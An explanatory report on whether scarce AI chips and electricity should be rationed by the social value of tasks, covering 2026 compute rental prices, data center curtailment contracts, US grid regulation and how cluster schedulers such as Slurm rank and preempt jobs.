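# Should scarce compute and power be rationed by the social value of AI tasks?

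## What is scarce, and how is it shared out now?

Rationing compute and power by social value would mean that, when AI chips or electricity run short, the tasks that matter most to society run first and the rest wait, slow down or stop. In most shortages today, prices, contracts and order of arrival decide which tasks run. Several different resources can run short, and a rule that suits one may not help with another.

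### Data centers, megawatts and the peak

AI systems run in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with the power supply and cooling to run them. Most of the work happens on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the largest seller. Operators link many computers into clusters, and software assigns jobs to them. A job may be a training run, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to make a model, or inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. A training run can usually stop and resume from a saved copy, but chatbot users will not wait long for a reply. The chips' processing capacity is called compute and is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

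A megawatt measures the rate at which electricity is used, and a megawatt-hour measures the amount used. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 100 megawatt-hours in an hour and 876,000 in a year. That is enough power to run about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 study by a research firm that tracks the chip market. OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, up from 600 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by a group that studies trends in AI.

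A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and storing large amounts of electricity is expensive. Utilities therefore build enough power plants, transformers and lines to meet the highest demand they expect, plus a reserve. That demand comes on a few very hot evenings or very cold mornings. Much of the equipment has spare capacity for most of the year, so a new data center may cause no trouble in 8,700 out of 8,760 hours.

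### Three different shortages

Power at peak hours runs short for only a few hours at a time and within one region, so spare power in Ireland can't relieve a shortage in Texas. If the 100-megawatt data center switched off for the 50 tightest hours of the year, it would give up only 5,000 megawatt-hours, less than 0.6 percent of its annual use. The grid could then manage without 100 megawatts of power plants and lines that it would otherwise need just for those hours. Curtailment contracts, under which a data center agrees to such cuts, are based on this tradeoff.

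Chip shortages last for months because factories cannot raise output quickly and buyers then have to install what they receive. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis found that new clusters of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, B300 and GB300, would not be ready until June or July. This shortage is much less local than the first, because a cluster in one country can handle requests from another. But chips are not all interchangeable. A big training run needs thousands of them on one fast network, so it cannot use a few hundred idle chips in each of twenty buildings.

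Shortages of grid connections last for years. Before a large site can draw power, the utility must study its effect on the network and often build a substation or a line. Developers wait in a connection queue, and some governments now set rules for who may move up.

Suppose a cluster operator stops a low-ranked training run on the hottest evening of the year, freeing, say, 20 megawatts for the grid. Nobody gains any compute, because the power is saved only while the chips sit idle, and giving them to a medical research team would restore the load. An operator could also move chip-hours from advertising to medicine all year without changing the building's power draw. Making more chips eases the compute shortage but worsens both power shortages. A new grid connection doesn't help a laboratory that needs chips this month, and the chip shortage that prompted the application may be over by the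 time the line is live.

A data center developer that agrees to go without grid power at peak hours can sometimes connect sooner, because the utility has less to build. The agreement only limits how much power the site may draw and when, so whoever runs the cluster still decides which tasks to cut back.

### How scarce is compute in late 2026?

Of the three, the chip shortage changes fastest. It tightened through most of 2026 and began to loosen in November.

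Rents are the best running measure of how scarce compute is, since most AI companies rent at least part of theirs. A one-year contract for the H100, an Nvidia chip of the generation before Blackwell, cost between $2.70 and $3.40 per chip-hour in the first half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The price then fell for more than two years, to around $1.70 in October 2025, before rising to $2.35 by March 2026. That rise understates how scarce chips were, because many customers could not rent them at any listed price. When SemiAnalysis tried to find as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

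Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published on May 25, 2026, tries to compare the world's capacity for inference with the demand for it, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. To estimate supply, it assumes that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in Epoch's count for the end of 2025 served only Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's own index.

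To serve a request, the chips first read all of it at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. They then write the answer token by token, which mainly takes memory traffic because they must fetch the model's weights again at every step. A rack can do the arithmetic for one batch of requests while it moves data for another, so the time per batch is the longer of the two totals. For a rack of 72 chips shared by B users, each sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back, Epoch AI estimated the arithmetic at 1.5 × B milliseconds and the memory traffic at 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. The two are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises the rack's output up to that point, after which it only makes everyone wait longer.

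Real racks produce fewer tokens than theory predicts. The researchers corrected for this using 111 measured runs of a sister model, which lowered their estimate for one GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. Across all the racks, they estimated 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens (a typical length for coding agents), and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. They expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

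Nobody measures demand directly, so Epoch AI estimated it from Google's token counts and from software engineers' use of AI. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, including input, of which perhaps 130 million were output. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent used AI daily according to a 2025 survey. If all these daily users used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Token use at Google and worldwide had been growing about tenfold a year.

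If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises about 2.9-fold. The table shows the results, treating both estimates as if they started on the same date.

| Length of request | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Demand catches up, starting from 0.2 billion | Demand catches up, starting from 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 18 months |
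| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | after 10 months | already short |

A range from "already" to "more than four years" is good evidence of direction but poor evidence of timing. The inputs are also rough. The calculation understates supply by counting only chips that make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, but overstates it by leaving those chips no time for training. The high figure for demand assumes that engineers' employers are as generous as Apple, and few are. Epoch AI itself warned that the comparison holds model size fixed, while smaller models keep catching up with larger ones and can take over their work cheaply. It therefore forecast that large models would cost more and everyday users would shift to small ones.

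Demand has kept growing since. On October 5, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending was quadrupling every year, according to a November 18 entry in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

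Then, in November, rents fell. Late in the month SpaceX, which rents out part of its large data centers, cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35 percent, according to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, which cited SemiAnalysis. The rate fell from $15 to $15.50 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post of November 30. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX offered to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5, against a going rate of $6.53. Brokers said some developers had rented too much, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, and its *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". For November as a whole,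 contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The 10 percent figure, also from SemiAnalysis, appeared on December 6 in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. For most of 2026, AI laboratories and big cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, and the market for shorter rentals almost stopped. By December, several large blocks of capacity were headed for that market. 凤凰网 lists more than 600 megawatts from an Nvidia program, a 3,000-megawatt build-out by SpaceX, and about 300 megawatts that new US export rules bar overseas customers from renting. A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

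Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that there are now two markets, with rents still climbing steeply for large clusters on fast networks and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 chips with slower links. Musk has capacity to rent out, so he has reason to talk the market up, but he is also a buyer. On December 5 he publicly asked to rent compute immediately to run inference for SpaceX's chatbot Grok, as 自由時報 reported in *馬斯克公開急租輝達GB300算力！揭大型GPU叢集租金逆勢上漲* (2026).

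The recent falls in rents also started from a high level. According to Parekh, B200 rents in an index of actual deals were down about 9 percent since early November but still up 48 percent since late August. SpaceX wants $5 for a discounted H200, more than twice the March price of a one-year contract for an H100, a chip of the same generation. List prices for the newest chips also rose. According to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median for the newest group went from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians are a rough guide because the mix of listings changes from month to month.

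In early December 2026, compute is expensive and large linked clusters are still hard to get, but buyers who need only a little or can wait are able to find some. Almost nothing was for rent in April, so a rationing body set up then would now be working in a quite different market.

### Five ways of sharing out

People can share out scarce goods by price, queue, equal ration, lottery, or ranking claimants on merit or need. There are examples of all five in AI and electricity.

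Price is the most familiar way to share out scarce compute and power. In spring 2026 customers competed to pay Amazon's cloud business $14 per chip-hour for B200s on "spot" terms, which let the seller take the chips back at short notice. Grid connections go to applicants in the order they applied, at least where nobody has changed the rules. Usage limits on AI subscriptions are close to an equal ration, since everyone on the same plan gets the same allowance. Epoch AI noted that by May 2026 Anthropic had reduced its quotas at peak hours. Lotteries are rare, but the Illinois Power Agency held one in 2019, when developers of community solar projects applied for more places than its support program had. Rolling blackouts involve ranking, since utilities generally try to spare the circuits that feed hospitals.

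Most real arrangements combine several methods of allocation. According to SemiAnalysis, providers who rent out chips by the hour, on demand, usually post a fixed price and keep it for long periods. Once all the chips are taken, new customers can't get them by paying the posted price, and whoever came first keeps them. In early 2026 the holders would not give up their chips, and some sublet part of their clusters. Larger contracts also involved a good deal of ranking. Sellers could choose among customers, insist on payment up front and set the start and end dates to suit themselves. They preferred five-year deals with big AI laboratories because banks lend against such contracts. A small company willing to pay the same hourly rate might still have lost out because its finances were weaker. Sellers of compute therefore already rank customers by their worth to the seller, and the proposal would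 replace or adjust that standard with worth to society.

### What exactly would be ranked?

Ranking AI by social value can mean at least four things: ranking sites, customers, kinds of work, or single jobs. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, shows how much these differ. It belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX, but in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its computing power, equal to about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

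A grid operator could rank Colossus 1 above or below a steelworks or another data center, because it knows where the building is and how many megawatts it draws. But the whole building would get one rank, even though its chips may be used to help a doctor and draft an advertisement at the same time.

Both compute suppliers and AI companies could rank their customers. SpaceX could put Anthropic ahead of Google, which also rents compute from it, and Anthropic could put a hospital ahead of an advertising agency. Even then, one customer's tasks may differ in social value, since the hospital may use the model both to read scans and to chase unpaid bills.

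Priority can also be set by kind of work across customers, such as inference before training or medicine before entertainment. Companies do this for their own reasons. Musk wants to rent outside chips for Grok's inference so that all the capacity at Colossus 2, the sister site, that isn't rented out can go to training. The finest level is the single job, where a person or program must judge each training run or batch of requests, usually based on claims from a customer who wants it to go first.

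How much AI compute a rationing rule would cover depends on who has to follow it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A rule that applied only to those five would miss many other uses, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds.

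The type of shortage also limits what anyone can rank. When chips are short, a cloud company can rank the customers or jobs waiting for them. When power demand peaks, the grid operator can choose among sites, and each site's operator can then choose among jobs. The decision to connect a site to the grid comes years before the site runs its first job, so officials who wanted to rank by social value at that stage would have only the developer's promises about what will run there.

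## What do data centers agree to give up when the grid runs short?

A data center with a curtailment agreement gives up part of its grid power for a small part of the year. Factories have accepted such terms for decades. This is called demand response, and it means that a customer uses less power when the grid is short of it, in return for a payment or some other benefit. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), reports that US regional grid operators had 33 gigawatts of demand response in 2023.

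Data centers mostly stayed out of programs that pay customers to use less power when the grid runs short. Many owe their own customers compensation for interruptions, some house several tenants who would have to agree on how to split the costs and rewards, and the payments were modest. Then the wait for a grid connection grew, to as much as seven to ten years at some utilities. This gave developers who had ignored the payments a good reason to consider cutting their power use in exchange for an earlier connection.

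### The terms of a cut

Contracts differ, and many are confidential. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) describe the basic parts in *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a policy brief that suggests minimum terms to state regulators.

The utility or grid operator starts a cut by sending the site a signal. The contract defines when they may do so, such as when regional reserves fall below a set level or when a line near the site fails and the remaining lines would overload. A site that accepts both triggers takes on more risk, since a line can fail even when the region has plenty of power.

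Under the suggested terms, the site has five to ten minutes to respond. Its contracted capacity is 100 megawatts, and it must limit its draw to half of that, or 50 megawatts. If it was using 70 when the signal came, it has to cut only 20. Other contracts measure the reduction from what the customer would otherwise have used, so the utility has to estimate that figure, and the customer gains if the estimate is too high.

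The site must be able to stay at the lower level for four hours at a time and be available for cuts in at least 2 percent of the hours in a year, or about 175. If the utility used all 175 hours and the site halved its draw each time, the data center would give up 8,750 megawatt-hours, or 1 percent of a full year's use. The four-hour and 2 percent figures are minimums because grid planners want to know how much help they can count on, but customers care more about the maximum. Two California utilities, PG&E and Southern California Edison, cap cuts in their interruptible programs at 180 hours a year or ten events a month.

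Data centers may be paid for agreeing to cut their power use when the grid runs short, which is called demand response. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people from Washington to Chicago. It holds auctions for capacity, meaning power plants and other resources that promise to be available when needed. The latest auction hit a price cap of $325 per megawatt-day, according to a Reuters story in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. At that price, 50 megawatts of demand response would earn about $5.9 million a year.

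That is not much to a company with expensive chips. Idling half of a 100-megawatt site's 48,000 or so GB300s for 175 hours would lose 4.2 million chip-hours, worth $21 million at $5 per chip-hour, a little below recent list prices. Connecting a year earlier would give the company up to 420 million chip-hours, worth $2.1 billion at the same price. These sums leave out the cost of the chips, and a utility would rarely use every hour it is entitled to. Still, they help explain why Walsh and colleagues consider faster connection the strongest incentive by far.

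The last part is the penalty for exceeding the agreed level. Utilities commonly charge a high rate for each extra kilowatt-hour, and they may also withdraw the discount or disconnect the site. A mild penalty would be dangerous because the utility may have relied on the data center's promise when it decided not to build a power plant.

A customer could also try to take non-firm (interruptible) service while power is plentiful, then ask for firm service, which the utility must supply at all times, when a shortage looks likely. PJM's new terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant include an "anti-toggling" rule against such switching, according to *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie.

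### How much new load would fit?

The Duke researchers estimated how much new demand US grids could take without new power plants if the new customers accepted cuts. They used hourly demand data from 2016 through 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the bodies that match supply and demand in each area. The 22 authorities cover 95 percent of the country's peak demand.

For each area, they took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand in those nine years as ceilings, on the reasoning that planners had prepared for at least that much. They then added the same amount of new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the ceiling, the new load had to shrink by the difference:

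cut in one hour = existing demand + new load − seasonal ceiling (or zero, if the sum is negative)

yearly curtailment rate = total of all hourly cuts ÷ (new load × hours in the year)

Suppose the ceiling is 100 gigawatts, existing demand is 97 and the new load is 5. The total is 102, so the new customers must cut 2 gigawatts, or 40 percent of their use. The researchers calculated the rate of cuts for each of nine years and averaged the results. A search program then found the amount of new load that brought the average to a chosen limit.

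| Limit on yearly curtailment | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 gigawatts | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A rate of 0.25 percent equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial. On average, the new customers keep at least half their power in 88 percent of the affected hours. The total of 76 gigawatts also exceeds the forecasts of the time, which had data centers adding as much as 65 gigawatts by 2029.

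The estimate leaves out the spare plants that grid operators keep in reserve above the highest demand they have seen, so the real room could be larger. But it also leaves out limits on how quickly plants can start up or change their output, which could make it smaller. Since each ceiling is the highest demand in the whole period, most cuts would fall in years of extreme weather, when a data center could lose much more than the nine-year average suggests.

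The most serious gap in the study is that it treats each area as if power could flow freely to any point in it. A new data center can leave regional demand below the ceiling and still overload the lines or the substation that serve it. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their totals as load that the grid could connect without any expansion.

Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, raises similar doubts in its June briefing *Is demand response a viable accelerator for grid interconnects?* (2026). The briefing considers agreements to leave the grid for the 100 to 400 hours of highest demand each year, close to the 85 to 366 hours that the Duke study found for limits of up to 1 percent. Uptime Institute accepts that such an agreement may speed up a connection, but expects it to help only a limited number of sites. The result depends on the region,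 the size of the project, how much of its load can be cut, the layout of the local grid and the size of the peak.

The regional totals may also fall short of the expected growth in demand. PJM expected demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them, according to the American Public Power Association. The Duke study found room in PJM for 18 gigawatts with cuts limited to 0.5 percent, and for 24 gigawatts with cuts limited to 1 percent. On those numbers, PJM would need longer cuts or more power plants even if every new data center agreed to be flexible.

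But the forecast may be too high. Utilities in the region have since lowered their estimates of large new loads. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, that PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new capacity, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it might now need as little as 630.

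### What Google and OpenAI have promised

Google has gone furthest in signed contracts. In March 2026 its contracts with several US utilities reached a total of 1 gigawatt of demand response, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026), a post by the company's head of advanced energy. The utilities include Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. When one of them needs to reduce demand, Google limits some of its machine-learning work or shifts it to another time or place. Terrell concedes that a data center can adjust its demand only so far, and that flexible demand will be possible only at certain locations.

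OpenAI's promise centers on a campus it plans in Effingham County, Georgia. Georgia Power will supply the campus with 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). OpenAI has committed to up to 1,000 megawatts of demand response there, according to Georgia Power (2026). The utility can reduce deliveries by that amount during peak demand, the local station WSB-TV reported. At full size, the campus would give up at most 31 percent of its power, well short of the 50 percent that Walsh and colleagues suggest as a minimum. Nobody can test the arrangement until the first power arrives in 2028.

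The staff of Georgia's utility regulator approved Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI in August 2026. According to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power’s massive contract with OpenAI* (2026), most of the new protections concern money. For instance, if a large customer leaves early, Georgia Power cannot charge households and small businesses for the lost revenue.

The contract was not public at that point, so outsiders could not check the notice period, the yearly hours or the penalty. Georgia Power promised a public summary within ten days and a report every six months. Critics had wanted more disclosure, and in NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, an organizer for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the utility should not be able to redact entire contracts.

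On November 2, OpenAI announced that it wants to make similar commitments at other US campuses that it develops itself, under the name Grid Protectors Program. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the depth, speed and length of the cuts will vary by campus, and that OpenAI will publish details as it settles them. Geman also quotes OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, as saying that the industry no longer insists on "five nines", or being available 99.999 percent of the time. That standard allows about five minutes of interruption a year, whereas even the mildest case in the Duke study involves 85 hours of partial cuts.

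### Who loses power first?

Voluntary agreements bind only the companies that sign them. If the grid still runs short, someone has to lose power, and US authorities have spent much of the past two years arguing over whether new data centers should lose it before nearby households.

A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, covers electricity customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows them to be cut off when other customers would otherwise be blacked out. In an emergency, the state's grid operator can also tell large sites to switch to their backup generators.

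Under the law, the Texas utility commission must review plans to place a large customer beside an existing power plant, an arrangement called co-location. In July 2026 the commission approved one for a data center next to a wind farm. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the final order requires the site to reduce its use quickly in a grid emergency but limits its part in demand response programs. This limit could keep the site from being paid for a cut it already owes. Wilden suggests that the order may become a template for similar projects.

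PJM has found compulsory cuts much harder to introduce. In August 2025 it proposed that new large customers be required to take non-firm service whenever the region lacked enough capacity to cover them. Data center companies and others objected, and PJM dropped the compulsory part that autumn. The shortage remained, and in June 2026 PJM warned that without action by the states, households might bear a disproportionate share of the costs and of the blackouts it orders in emergencies (PJM 2026).

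PJM then tried again with a plan that included a registry of large users, who could face cuts across 13 states (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, July 2026). The details PJM filed on August 13 covered new customers of 50 megawatts or more (PJM, *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal*). These customers could bring new capacity, have PJM's special purchase cover their needs, or face cuts when the region ran short (Data Center Frontier, *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*).

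The plan divided those cuts among zones in proportion to each zone's share of new large load without new capacity to serve it. If the region were 1,500 megawatts short and had 6,000 megawatts of such load, a zone with 2,000 of those megawatts would have to cut 500. These cuts would come before PJM called on the customers it pays for demand response, and before any homes lost power. So the plan ranked customers by when they connected and whether someone had supplied new capacity for them.

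The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates regional grid operators, rejected most of the plan on October 9. It found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while the states control retail service, including the terms on which a utility supplies a data center. PJM had already admitted that it had no authority to cut off individual sites and would need the states' cooperation.

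PJM has non-firm terms for co-located data centers. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026), FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to create three new services for these data centers and accepted some of the rates and terms in June 2026. One of the three gives the customer only limited grid access, which PJM can interrupt.

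The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, has designed a non-firm service for large customers in general. A data center could connect before the region has enough lines and power plants to serve it around the clock if it accepted interruptions in the meantime. Many voluntary contracts similarly offer an earlier start in exchange for flexibility. PJM's August plan, by contrast, would have imposed cuts on customers who might never have chosen them.

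FERC is now pressing for rules of this sort nationwide. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked it to speed up connections for large loads. The department's proposal offered sites above 20 megawatts a 60-day connection study if they agreed to cuts, according to a table on the Compute Law Blog. In its June 18 order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited complaints that grids were not connecting large loads efficiently. It sent similar orders to the other regional operators under its authority and left areas without such an operator for later, according to the law firm White & Case. Each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to deal with the problems, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

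Five grid operators have sent FERC different plans for connecting large customers, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM now wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a single one-year review, while other operators focus on flexible loads, on customers who bring their own capacity, or on who pays. It dates the filings to November 16, and other parties have 30 days to comment, so none of the plans was final in early December.

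Congress may settle part of the dispute over who has authority. According to Geman, a Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states require data centers to sometimes limit their power use as a condition of grid service. For now, the Texas law is the clearest example of a mandatory cut for new data centers, while PJM still relies on contracts and federal emergency orders.

### Complying without stopping a single job

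A utility measures a cut at the meter where the site joins the grid. A data center that has to go from 100 megawatts to 50 can slow jobs, stop them, or send them to another region. It can also keep every chip running and supply the other 50 megawatts itself. The Duke study counts all of these as curtailment.

To cover a four-hour cut with batteries, the site would need to store at least 200 megawatt-hours. It could recharge them overnight, when demand is low, using slightly more energy than they delivered. The site produces no exhaust, and users notice nothing. But if the cut lasts six hours, or a second one comes before the batteries are full, the operator has to find another source of power or stop some jobs.

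Most data centers already have diesel generators in case the grid fails. On July 22, 2026, data centers in PJM's region switched nearly 3.9 gigawatts of load from the grid to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission system. PJM (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in its history. Nobody had asked the data centers to switch, but the event shows how much load can move to backup power.

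It also shows why cuts need notice and coordination. When that much demand disappears at once, the excess supply can make voltage and frequency swing across a wide area. On November 16 PJM proposed rules to keep data centers connected during ordinary disturbances. A flexible site must therefore be able to stay connected through voltage dips and still disconnect when the operator asks.

PJM already has a procedure for using these generators in an emergency, but it first needs an order from the Department of Energy. Data centers must then be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes of PJM's instruction, according to PJM's *Manual 13 Revision 98 Executive Summary* (2026). Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026) reports that the department issued such an order on May 18, 2026, letting PJM cut off data centers with backup generation as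 a last resort before rolling blackouts. Data center operators may get little warning. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure*, which concerns an earlier federal order, says the final stages of an emergency can follow quickly after PJM has called on demand response.

Running backup diesel generators makes the air dirtier for people who live nearby. Diesel exhaust contains fine soot, which harms the lungs and heart, and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone in sunlight. Summer power shortages tend to come on hot, sunny days, when ozone is often already high. The older data centers in the Duke study's comparison rely on diesel generators that meet a US standard called Tier 2. For large engines, that standard allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour. Generators replacing 50 megawatts of grid power could therefore emit up to 1.3 metric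 tons of these pollutants in four hours, and up to 56 metric tons a year if they ran for 175 hours. The newer Tier 4 standard allows about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide.

Pollution concerns and the resulting regulations have limited how much data centers use their generators. Walsh and colleagues add that the generators are meant for rare emergencies, not for regular, longer use. A few hours of diesel exhaust may be better than a blackout that reaches homes with sick people in them. Running generators routinely to meet a contract that got the developer an earlier connection is harder to justify, especially when batteries could supply much of the power.

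Data centers that run on backup power can also take a cut in electricity without rationing any computing. If a site does stop some jobs, the utility does not choose which ones. The minimum terms that Walsh and colleagues suggest cover how deep a cut goes, how fast it comes, how long it lasts and how many hours a year the site must be available. PJM's proposed registry would have recorded each site's size, location, starting date, backup generation and fuel. These agreements and rules ration megawatts regardless of what the computing is for, so a data center can meet its contract in full by stopping a cancer research project while keeping an advertising system running.

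## How does a cluster choose which jobs to slow or stop?

The contract with the utility sets the size and timing of a power cut, but software in the data center, called the scheduler, usually decides which jobs to slow or stop. The scheduler makes similar choices all year, because a busy cluster often has more jobs waiting than free chips. It follows rules written by the cluster's operator, which reflect how much each customer or project matters to the operator and how much delay each job can tolerate. The rules normally don't include a job's value to society.

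### A score for every waiting job

The simplest rule is to run jobs in the order they arrive. This leaves chips idle, because a job that needs 500 of them can hold up dozens of small jobs while it waits for enough to come free. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is called backfilling. The scheduler works out when the large job can start and lets smaller ones use the idle chips as long as they don't delay it.

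Most operators also want some jobs to overtake others. Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on supercomputers and AI clusters, gives each waiting job a score. The score is a weighted sum, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a manual page from the company that maintains Slurm. Its main terms are:

priority = (age weight × waiting time) + (fair-share weight × fair share) + (size weight × job size) + (class weight × service class)

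Each factor runs from 0 to 1. The waiting-time factor reaches 1 after seven days, unless the operator sets another period. Fair share is high for users who have recently used less of the cluster than their allotted portion, and the weight given to past use halves every week. The job-size factor normally favors large jobs, though one setting reverses this. Service class is a label such as "urgent" or "standard". The full formula has several more terms, including one for the partition (the group of machines a job is submitted to) and one that administrators can set themselves.

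The cluster's administrators set the weights in a configuration file. Users can lower their own jobs' scores but need special privileges to raise them.

One of SchedMD's sample files gives fair share a weight of 10,000, waiting time and job size 1,000 each, and service class zero. Suppose job A has waited for the maximum time, belongs to a group that has used the cluster heavily (fair share 0.3), and is small (size 0.1). Its score is 1,000 + 3,000 + 100 = 4,100. Job B has just arrived from a group that has used the cluster little (0.6) and is medium-sized (0.5), so it scores 6,500 and goes first. If the administrators raise the weight on service class to 5,000 and put only A in the top class, A's score becomes 9,100 and it overtakes B. The score is the same whether they do this because A is medical research or because its owner pays more.

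The weights can also make a job's priority depend almost entirely on one factor. e-INFRA CZ's *job priority*, a help page from a Czech provider of research computing, lists a weight of 1 billion for the partition, 10 million for fair share and 100,000 for waiting time. A 1 percent difference in the partition factor therefore affects priority as much as the difference between the lowest and highest fair-share scores, and more than any amount of waiting can offset.

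### Stopping a job that is already running

The score only puts waiting jobs in order. To give an urgent job chips right away, the scheduler may have to stop a job that is already running, which engineers call preemption. Slurm turns preemption off by default. Once an operator turns it on, jobs from a higher priority class can displace jobs from a lower one.

SchedMD's *Preemption* gives an example with five machines, each running one low-priority job. When a user submits a 30-second high-priority job that needs three machines, Slurm suspends three of the five jobs, runs the new one, and then resumes the three where they stopped. The other two keep running.

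The operator decides whether Slurm cancels a displaced job, puts it back in the queue, or suspends it in memory. A suspended job can resume quickly, but it still takes up memory.

Slurm also departs from strict priority order when doing so means stopping fewer jobs. Suppose an urgent job needs eight machines, and the jobs it could displace, from lowest priority to highest, use two, four and eight. Following that order would stop all three. Slurm instead stops only the eight-machine job, which frees enough machines by itself, even though it ranks above the other two.

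Stopping a training run wastes any work done since its last checkpoint, or saved copy. If a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, a stop without warning loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, that is $25,000. Slurm can give a job a grace period to save its progress, but the default is zero seconds, so the operator has to set one.

### From a priority list to a power cut

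To reduce power use in response to a grid signal, the scheduler has to leave chips idle or run them more slowly. Preempting a job is not enough, since its chips go straight to another job.

A cluster can slow jobs by capping the power each chip may use. The chip then lowers its clock speed and voltage to stay under the cap. Power falls faster than speed, at least at first. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (Su, Du and Wang, 2026) describes a model in which the variable part of a server's power rises with the cube of its clock speed, so a clock running 10 percent slower would cut that part by 27 percent. The total saving is smaller because some of the power doesn't depend on the clock.

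The operator can also run a training job on fewer chips, delay jobs that have not started, or send work to another region. Moving inference is fairly easy if a second cluster already holds a copy of the model. Moving a training run also requires moving its data and checkpoint. Mytton argues in *Why don't data centers participate in demand response?* that demand-response payments are negligible compared with the risks and costs of moving work. That argument is weaker when the reward is an earlier grid connection.

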